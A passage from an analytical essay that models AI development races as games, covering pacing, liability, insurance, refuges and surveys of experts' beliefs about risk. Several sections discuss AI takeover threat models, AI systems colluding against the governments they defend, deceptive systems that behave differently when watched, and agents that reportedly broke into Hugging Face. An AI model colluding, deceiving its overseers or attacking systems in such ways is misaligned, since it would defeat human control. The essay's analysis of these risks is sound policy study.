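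- *λ*(*x*) = 0 when *x* ≤ 0
- *λ*(*x*) = *λ*₀ + *φ*(*x*) when *x* > 0.

*λ*₀ is any sudden jump in danger at the threshold, and *φ* is extra danger that starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrink at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it do so.

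Suppose that the hazard is constant above the threshold. Two firms that race together grow their profits faster than two that pace together, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they face the hazard. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If the hazard varies with distance, *λ* becomes the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value as the varying one does. A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a leader whose rival always races. By slowing to the speed of the threshold, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If *λ* is above this cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader even though its rival keeps racing.

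To see the three regions, suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% a year, *g* is one half, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. These rates have the same proportions as those in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. The table gives values as multiples of a firm's current annual profit, for firms that start level with each other, at the safety threshold.

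| Annual hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| **9%** | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| **12%** | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

A worse danger can therefore stop the race. A hazard of 3% a year counts as "low" in this model, even though it adds up to about 26% over a decade. The firms accept it because they count only their own lost profits. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, and a 3% hazard would be enough to support pacing.

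The result is also less reassuring for a race that has gone too far. In the example with a 12% hazard, level firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.9 years. If it would take longer, they will race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while leaving them in danger.

Firms can also stop late when they observe each other perfectly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and a danger that comes from developing AI rather than having it. Each firm knows that if it stops at a certain point, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The firms therefore never race past the point where one firm's gain from continuing after its rival has stopped equals the hazard.

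That point may be well beyond the one that is best for the two firms jointly. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a year, with *α* and *β* as before. Each firm continues until the hazard reaches 20%, which takes ten years and carries a 63% chance of disaster. If the firms chose a common date to maximise their joint profits, they would stop after five years, with a 22% chance of disaster. They continue for longer when they decide separately because part of each firm's gain comes at its rival's expense, and neither takes that loss into account.

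### What rivals cannot see

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models depend on rivals noticing a change of pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that develop systems internally and reveal them only at deployment, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks a pattern of pacing can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out, and it keeps its lead even if the rival races from then on.

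Below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough to sustain pacing. Between the cutoffs, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. With the rates used above, the longest such delay is about 10 months when the hazard is 6% a year, two years at 7% and six years at 9%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained whatever the delay. But joint racing is also an equilibrium whatever the delay, so greater danger no longer guarantees pacing.

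Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before deployment. Information about a rival's pace lets a firm reward restraint and respond to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but in their model the information is about capabilities, and each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Teams use the information to judge how much risk they need to take to win.

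Firms' beliefs about each other also matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

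### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, an actor that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys, because its rival will deploy instead. We can relax this assumption by letting *q* be the probability that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system if the actor holds back. If neither deploys, both get 0. When the winner takes everything, deploying is then better than waiting if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

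When *q* is 1, the right-hand side is zero, which is Tan's result. The table gives the value at which an actor would deploy, with *I* at 1 and *π* at 50% as before.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | *D* = 20 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **90%** | 4 | 12 | 102 |
| **50%** | 12 | 52 | 502 |
| **0%** | 22 | 102 | 1,002 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to go ahead. Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter, and for an existential catastrophe it could matter a great deal. Tan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is therefore largely about what determines *q*.

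Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy also refrains, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons because the user is likely to become infected. A state can avoid that danger by not using the weapon, unless its enemy uses one.

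Irreversibility also matters, but its effect depends on which action is irreversible. Tan's race ends with one deployment, after which the follower can do nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can't reverse a decision to stop. This encourages restraint, because a firm that has stopped can't later take advantage of a rival that followed its example.

In Tan's model, second place is worth almost nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the follower keeps earning profits and can catch up. A follower may even benefit from being late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. This gives them a reason to wait only if people would survive those experiments.

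Delay must also reduce the danger for somebody. In Gan's model with three racing laboratories, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73% if all three took an extra month, and to about 74% if only one did. Without progress in safety research, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. Tan also assumes that systems become safer with time, but compares leading and following at the same moment, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of both actors waiting.

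### Which model fits a given race

| | Tan's model fits better if | Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor holds back** | A rival soon takes the same risk | The danger falls, or the rival slows down too |
| **The decision** | A single deployment settles the race | Actors take many steps and can change pace |
| **Second place** | Is worth almost nothing | Still brings profits and a chance to catch up |
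| **A rival's change of pace** | Becomes visible too late | Becomes visible in time to respond |

The first row is the most important because the others matter mainly through their effect on what a rival will do. If the answers are mixed, estimating *q* and using the inequality above is better than choosing one model.

Tan's model is close to the case of two states that each have a finished system, can't see inside each other's data centres and expect the loser to lose its independence. Convincing both governments that a catastrophe would be even worse than they thought may achieve little. They need a guarantee about what the loser would keep, or some way to prevent either state from deploying its system.

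Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better fit for two companies that release a new AI model every few months, share a market and let outside evaluators report on their unreleased systems. Evidence of greater danger could persuade these companies to slow down. One can judge whether it would by comparing the annual hazard with the profit growth each company would give up. The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development rely on conditions like these.

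The same race can also move from one model to the other. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was far from being able to deploy. But once the rival learned that the leader was about to finish, it might deploy an unsafe system first. An agreement that relies on gradual, visible restraint could therefore work for years and fail at the end, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. The two sides would probably agree on the shares more easily before either knew who would win.

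## Relaxing the assumption, one change at a time

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what a rival would do, but their models all assume that a catastrophe would harm every actor in the race. An actor that expected to escape the harm would choose differently. Dasdan states the premise of shared harm as an assumption and considers how much of the argument holds without it.

### The likely winner

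A prisoner's dilemma requires every actor to prefer general restraint to a general race. An actor that expects to win might not, because the race offers it an enormous prize and an agreement would make it share. Dasdan gives three reasons why even this actor should prefer restraint:

- The winner can't escape a catastrophe. If capabilities improve faster than developers can check them, the winner may deploy a system before it has control of it, and winning could be worth less than nothing.
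- Nobody knows in advance who will win. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models suggested in early 2025 that leads are less secure than they look.
- A lead may not last, because rivals can copy a system, steal it or discover the same methods themselves.

These reasons work together. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and each would get 50 under restraint. An actor with an 80% chance of winning expects 80 from the race, before counting any catastrophe, so it prefers restraint only if its expected loss from a catastrophe is more than 30. If its chance of winning were 50%, any expected loss would be enough. If rivals would soon catch up, so that the winner got 60 and the loser 40, the actor with an 80% chance would expect 56 and would prefer restraint if its expected loss were more than 6.

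The claim that leads are temporary is the most doubtful of the three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same growth path. Suppose a country's output is 1 divided by the number of years until its growth would in theory become infinite, and one country is a year ahead of another. When the follower has ten years left, the leader is 11% richer. When the follower has two years left, the leader is twice as rich. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. The leader might also use a temporary advantage to seize sources of power that nobody has exploited yet and make its dominance permanent.

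Dasdan says his defence depends on two empirical conditions. Catastrophe has to be likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-take-all prize, and actors have to take that risk into account. He doesn't estimate the probabilities or payoffs, and he calls the second condition "more tenuous".

If actors ignore the existential risk, he thinks a less serious coordination failure may remain. Laboratories would duplicate each other's research, bid up salaries, commit huge sums to uncertain returns and build data centres that better algorithms could make less valuable. But he adds that duplicated spending alone would not make this a tragedy in his sense, because all the participants would also have to prefer coordinated investment.

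Dasdan scores both cases on a "Tragedy Index", the geometric mean of grades for five factors: the number of actors, the harm they do each other, the incentive to race when others do, the collective loss, and the difficulty of enforcement. Each grade runs from low (10) to extreme (10,000). Advanced AI gets two grades of high and three of extreme, for an index of 3,981. In the lower-stakes case, the incentive and the collective loss fall from extreme to high, which lowers the index to about 1,585, still above the 1,000 he gives to climate change and to nuclear rivalry.

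We can conclude little from the figure of 1,585, because Dasdan calls the index a heuristic, assigns the grades himself and describes the choice of powers of ten as somewhat arbitrary. A high score also doesn't establish that racing is the dominant strategy. His lower-stakes case reduces the loss for everyone rather than letting some actors escape it.

### When the harm is unequal

Neither Dasdan nor Conitzer works out what happens when some actors escape the harm, but a small extension of Conitzer's equal-harm game can show this. As before, an actor gains 1 by going ahead, and the risks of two projects add up. Now suppose each project harms its builder by *ar* and the other actor by *br*. Conitzer's game is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1.

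| | Second holds back | Second goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0, 0 | −*br*, 1 − *ar* |
| **First goes ahead** | 1 − *ar*, −*br* | 1 − (*a* + *b*)*r*, 1 − (*a* + *b*)*r* |

Whatever the other actor does, going ahead changes an actor's own payoff by 1 − *ar*, so it is dominant when *r* is below 1/*a*. Both actors would prefer general restraint to a general race when (*a* + *b*)*r* is more than 1. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

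1/(*a* + *b*) < *r* < 1/*a*.

If *a* is 0, there is no upper limit. If *b* is 0, the two limits are the same and no dilemma can exist.

The table gives one actor's payoffs when *r* is 3/2. If neither actor goes ahead, both get 0.

| Who bears the harm | Only this actor goes ahead | Only the other does | Both do | Dilemma exists for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both equally (*a* = 1, *b* = 1)** | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | From 0.5 to 1 |
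| **The builder half as much (*a* = 1/2, *b* = 1)** | 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.25 | From 0.67 to 2 |
| **Only the other actor (*a* = 0, *b* = 1)** | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Above 1 |
| **Only the builder (*a* = 1, *b* = 0)** | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Never |

When the harm from each project falls equally on both actors, restraint is each actor's dominant strategy and both get 0. Halving the builder's share cuts the total harm from each project by a quarter, but both actors now go ahead and end up at −1.25. Sparing the builder completely cuts the total harm by half, but both still go ahead and end up at −0.5. Both would have been better off with the original, more harmful technology, because each would have had a selfish reason to hold back. If the harm falls only on the builder, each actor holds back for its own sake, so they don't need a treaty.

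Sparing the builder creates a dilemma when a catastrophe does the other actor more harm than the project is worth, which is the case that people worried about existential risk have in mind. When the harm is smaller, both actors can build and still come out ahead. At an *r* of 3/4, for example, each gains 0.25 if builders escape, whereas the equal-harm game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The game also assumes that both actors can build advanced AI. A country with no AI industry has no restraint to offer in exchange for anyone else's. If a builder that escapes the harm goes ahead, the builder and the country have a plain conflict of interest, and the country has to rely on law, payment or pressure.

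### Harm that stays with the builder

Some AI accidents already come close to the last row of the table, at least between countries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a country that fails to regulate AI will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so there is no straightforward reason for an arms race between countries. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Many countries turned against nuclear power because people felt the effects of accidents locally.

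This argument covers only accidents with otherwise harmless applications. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI and treat cyberattacks separately, as misuse. Even an accident can cross borders if an AI system acts over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Within a country, a company's accidents often hurt other people, but the law can make the company pay for the harm. Suppose the builder escapes all the harm and *r* is 3/2. If a court makes the builder pay more than two thirds of the other actor's loss, going ahead is no longer worthwhile for it. Full compensation has the same effect on the builder's choice as suffering all the harm itself.

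Narayanan and Kapoor think this is how races over safety usually end. They list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation as industries where companies cut corners until regulation made them bear the costs. Their AI example is self-driving cars. Waymo was reportedly the most careful of four companies and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, fell behind after losing its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, but Cruise's case is good evidence that a regulator can use a licence to turn a danger to pedestrians into a loss for the company.

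Social media is their counterexample. It is much harder to establish that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than to find out whose car hit them, so companies have had less reason to make these algorithms safe.

Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a project is worth $100 billion to a company and has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion, so the company goes ahead.

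Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for part of the risk it creates before any disaster happens. If a company had to buy $100 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% annual probability, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the company $500 million a year, if the insurer could verify the precaution and lowered the premium to match.

Insurance can also make companies careless, since the insurer pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares this effect with what insurers can do to reduce harm, such as inspecting their customers, refusing cover to unsafe ones and paying for safety research. Some insurers have spread good practices, but others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance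 company, though the company did not fund the research.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because markets do little to discourage them. He recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a specialised mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual would pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a financial reason to want the others inspected. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it set up just to insure itself.

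This remedy is realistic for severe accidents after which courts and insurers still function. For extinction, the payment has to be made beforehand, as with Tan's deposit.

### A system that obeys its builder

A builder that keeps control of a very powerful system may be able to use it against everyone else without suffering harm itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, for example, that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could make coups easier.

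In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future, if somebody builds superintelligence before 2100 and AI systems faithfully obey whoever is in charge of them. Scenarios involving a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. The most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own governments could see the danger and stop them.

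These are largely one person's gut estimates, but they are enough to justify planning for this case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other ways of correcting it would fail. An army that obeys one person might be part of that explanation, since past rulers have depended on soldiers who could refuse orders.

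A struggle for power differs from the game above because only one side can win it. Suppose the winner gains 1, the loser loses *v*, and an actor wins with probability *w* if both race. It expects *w* − (1 − *w*)*v* from the race, so it prefers the race to general restraint when

*w* > *v*/(1 + *v*).

If *v* is 3, an actor needs more than a 75% chance of winning to expect a gain from the race. Two equal rivals each expect −1, but racing is still the dominant strategy for both, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A favourite with an 80% chance expects to gain 0.2, so it has no reason to accept an agreement that only restores the status quo. Its rival expects to lose 2.2, however, and so has reason to offer the favourite something for holding back, such as a share of the profits or a security guarantee.

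Uncertainty about who will win now replaces shared risk as the reason to cooperate. *v* also has to describe the decision-maker, because a president who expects to rule the world may gain from victory even if his own citizens lose their freedom. In that case, a treaty between states doesn't deal with the danger at home, so the remedy also has to limit who can command the system.

Two popular responses to a shared risk can make this problem worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single global project would end the race but, as Dasdan warns, could give that project permanent control. Research that makes AI systems obey their owners lowers *a* directly, but it lowers *b* only if the owners want to avoid hurting other people. In the table, reducing *a* from 1 to 1/2 turned mutual restraint into a race.

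### Islands, bunkers and other planets

A builder that can't control its system might still hope to hide from it. If a refuge would save a fraction *f* of what the builder stands to lose, *a* falls from 1 to 1 − *f*, and going ahead becomes dominant when

*f* > 1 − 1/*r*.

The refuge has to save a third of the loss when *r* is 3/2 and more than 90% when *r* is 10. With the earlier figures of a $1 trillion gain from a state's project and a $50 trillion loss in a catastrophe, an *r* of 10 corresponds to a 20% risk. A bunker for the cabinet would save a tiny part of that $50 trillion, but it might save most of what a particular minister cares about, and that minister may have a vote on whether to go ahead.

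How well a refuge works depends on the catastrophe. A remote island might escape a pathogen if it closed its borders in time, and a stocked bunker might get people through a short collapse of the power grid. Neither is much use against a hostile system still active when the food runs out. Even space, which seems to offer the most distance, may not be far enough. Conitzer recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once pointed out to Elon Musk that AI could follow people to another planet, and adds that we can't leave Earth anyway.

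Actually escaping the most powerful systems is therefore the least realistic exception to the assumption. But a builder who falsely believes they can escape would make the same choice as one who can, and that belief may be easier to acquire than a real escape.

Suppose only one of two builders has a perfect refuge, so its *a* is 0 while its rival's is still 1. If *r* is 3/2, the protected builder builds and gets 1, and the rival holds back and gets −1.5. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the protected builder prefers this outcome to both holding back. The rival would have to pay the protected builder more than 1 to get it to stop, and would be willing to pay up to 1.5.

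The public refuges Shulman and Thornley propose would let a few survivors rebuild civilisation, but they would not tempt an AI developer that didn't expect to be among those survivors. A government could therefore build them without encouraging a race if it kept places from the people who decide how fast to develop AI, perhaps by allocating them by lottery.

Refuges and other preparations can affect whether a disaster becomes an extinction, but one objection is that they distract from prevention. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on more powerful systems. Resilience has no value after an extinction, so the objection works best against preparations that would fail in the scenarios people fear most.

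### Defending against AI with AI

Defensive AI might protect people without moving them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can use it to search for weaknesses in a system before attackers find them. For example, Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar potential in systems that screen for dangerous genetic sequences. They also warn that restricting AI could leave defenders without good tools while determined attackers train their own.

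In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) agrees that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. But she thinks relying on AI this way would be extremely precarious. Every army would eventually depend on AI systems, and developers would probably have trained all of these systems in broadly similar ways. If the systems defending the United States and China both had goals that conflicted with people's, they might cooperate against the two governments, even if their goals differed from each other's.

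So defensive AI is realistic against attacks by people and weaker systems, and less dependable against the loss of control it would be most valuable for. Its effect on the race depends on whom it protects:

- If a company keeps a defence for itself, the defence is a club good that lowers *a* and leaves *b* alone. It can start a race in the same way as a private refuge.
- If the defence protects everybody, as a repair to widely used software does, it lowers *r*. This can also start a race if the defence is only partly effective. In the equal-harm game, cutting *r* from 3/2 to 3/4 takes both actors from mutual restraint, where each gets 0, to a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets −0.5. Only when *r* falls below 1/2 are they better off going ahead.

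That is a reason to share defences widely and to keep any limits on development until the defences are good enough. If the actors are already racing at an *r* of 3/2, the same defence improves their payoffs from −2 to −0.5.

### Actors who think the danger is small

Many people reject the premise because they doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe at all. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The essay followed a public exchange between Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonourable. Other sceptics more directly address who would suffer and whether people could recover.

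Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also doubt that a dangerously literal system would ever get much power, because a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would fail long before anyone let it run a factory.

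The obvious objection is Bostrom's treacherous turn, since a deceptive system would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that they expect AI to help detect, and they also want several layers of protection outside the model. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that control is enough even if AI systems don't share human goals.

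Calling a risk speculative doesn't settle what a cautious actor should do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a project is harmless and a 10% chance that *r* is 15. The average *r* is 1.5, so in the equal-harm game an actor that had to decide now would hold back. If it could find out first, it would go ahead only in the harmless case, for an expected gain of 0.9. So if research can resolve the uncertainty, that is a reason to do it before going ahead. Unlike the asteroid that astronomers watched, however, an AI system might behave differently because it is being watched.

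Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems need people to supply energy, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this and try to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only after automating mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. The argument is sound while the dependence lasts, but dependence gives the system a reason to protect only the people it needs, such as power-station workers, and not its builder's shareholders.

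Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might miss these chances. Companies and governments that kept their workers would lose out to those that replaced them with AI. As companies earned more from AI, they could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, making the change harder to stop. A state that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would also have less need to keep its citizens prosperous. People could permanently lose their influence this way without a sudden takeover, so the absence of a dramatic accident doesn't show that the damage is recoverable.

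Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI could defeat an army. As a company commander in the American military, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Most equipment is guarded, offline and controlled by people, and armies change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that AI might overcome any one obstacle but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them.

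If a takeover needed five independent steps with an even chance each, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. The steps probably aren't independent, though, since a system capable of one would be more likely to manage the others. Armies can also change faster during a war. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, as Dasdan reports, and by late 2025 some of them could pursue and strike a target without human help once they had locked onto it, though most drones there still have human pilots. Steckler's evidence is good reason to doubt a takeover by force in the near future, but it is less relevant to a pathogen or to the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

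The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that forecasts that machines will soon build something smarter than people are pure speculation, because nobody can say which operations a machine would carry out to do it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would rule out predicting almost any invention before somebody knew how to make it.

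In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball sees the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Conitzer wonders whether any company would really advertise its product by saying how much damage it could do, and believes many of the worried employees are sincere. Even if a company did gain from the story, that would be a reason to check its evidence, but it wouldn't show that the danger is unreal.

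If the sceptics are right and *r* is well below 1/2, both actors do better by going ahead, and a treaty to stop them would make both worse off. If the actors believe this but *r* is really 3/2, each expects a payoff of 0.5 from a race but gets −2. They would see no point in inspections and penalties, but evidence might change their minds, for example from tests whose results both sides agree in advance to accept as a warning.

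### Remedies for each departure

| Departure from the premise | New game | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **The stakes are lower for everyone** | A dilemma only if all would prefer coordinated investment | Joint investment, if all would gain from it |
| **Harm falls only on the builder** | No dilemma | Accurate information about the builder's own risk |
| **The builder escapes, but the law can make it pay** | No dilemma if it pays for all the harm | Liability and compulsory insurance, with deposits for losses too large to collect afterwards |
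| **The builder controls the system and can seize power** | A dilemma between equals, but a clear favourite prefers to race | A share of the prize for the loser, security guarantees, and limits on who commands the system |
| **Every builder has a good refuge** | A dilemma if the harm to others is large enough | An enforced agreement, and no reserved places for decision-makers |
| **One builder has a good refuge** | It goes ahead while an exposed rival may hold back | Payment or pressure |
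| **Defensive AI protects everyone** | A dilemma if protection is partial, none if it is good enough | Shared defences, and limits until they are good enough |
| **Actors think the risk is small** | Each sees no dilemma and goes ahead | Research and warning signs agreed in advance |

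## Comparing the result with what companies and governments do

The models of races suggest four kinds of actor, who would respond differently to the same danger.

| Actor | Admits the danger? | While rivals race | If rivals reliably hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider in a prisoner's dilemma** | Yes | Races and spends too little on safety | Still races |
| **Player in an assurance game** | Yes | Races, but offers restraint if others join | Holds back |
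| **Disbeliever** | No | Races | Still races |
| **Actor with enough at stake** | Yes | Holds back alone | Holds back |

The first two are hard to tell apart because both keep building while their rivals do, and both have reason to call for an agreement that binds everyone, since they would gain from it. They behave differently only once rivals reliably hold back, which has not happened yet.

### What researchers and the public believe

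*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the usual baseline for researchers' beliefs. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for it in 2023. In one question, they asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

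Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective for granted. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been either more likely or less likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with one median of 10% and the rest at 5%. This is good evidence that the exact wording mattered little, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because all four versions were about extinction or something like it.

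Researchers respond differently to open questions. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them, and 3% mentioned existential risk. Intelligibberish is an anonymous website, so its account is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, the two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still mention misinformation first.

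Newer surveys don't show whether researchers have become more worried. The audience at a 2026 Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion, but they had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the question slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, but still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for human opinion.

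For the American public, Roussel and colleagues cite three polls:

- In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.
- In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% thought that AI posed risks to humanity.
- In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% opposed developing it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

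Roussel and colleagues combine these polls with expert statements and government actions to argue that people increasingly recognise the harm losing control would do. The polls alone can't establish a trend, because each used a different question.

### What company leaders say they believe

Several leaders of the AI race say openly that it is dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By contrast, Grey and Segerie list an estimate below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

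Some employees give higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who replied that he agreed AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People who speak out are not a random sample of employees, but these estimates make it hard to argue that everyone in the industry is a disbeliever.

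To see whether someone could believe these numbers and keep building, suppose four equal actors each run a project, and each project has the same independent chance of causing the catastrophe. The table uses the stakes from the payoff examples, where a company could gain $100 billion or lose $1 trillion, and a state could gain $1 trillion or lose $50 trillion.

| Total risk | Risk from each project | Four companies | Four states |
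|---|---|---|---|
| **5% (median researcher)** | 1.3% | All gain by going ahead | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **10% (Amodei's low figure)** | 2.6% | On the edge of a dilemma | Restraint is dominant |
| **16.2% (mean researcher)** | 4.3% | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint is dominant |
| **25% (Amodei's high figure)** | 6.9% | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint is dominant |

So a company whose leader sincerely puts the risk at 25% could still be tempted to race, and would have good reason to ask for a general slowdown. A state with the same belief would stop on its own. The stakes are invented and Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, but the comparison shows why a company that keeps building can be sincere in its public warnings.

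### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

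1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the dissenters.

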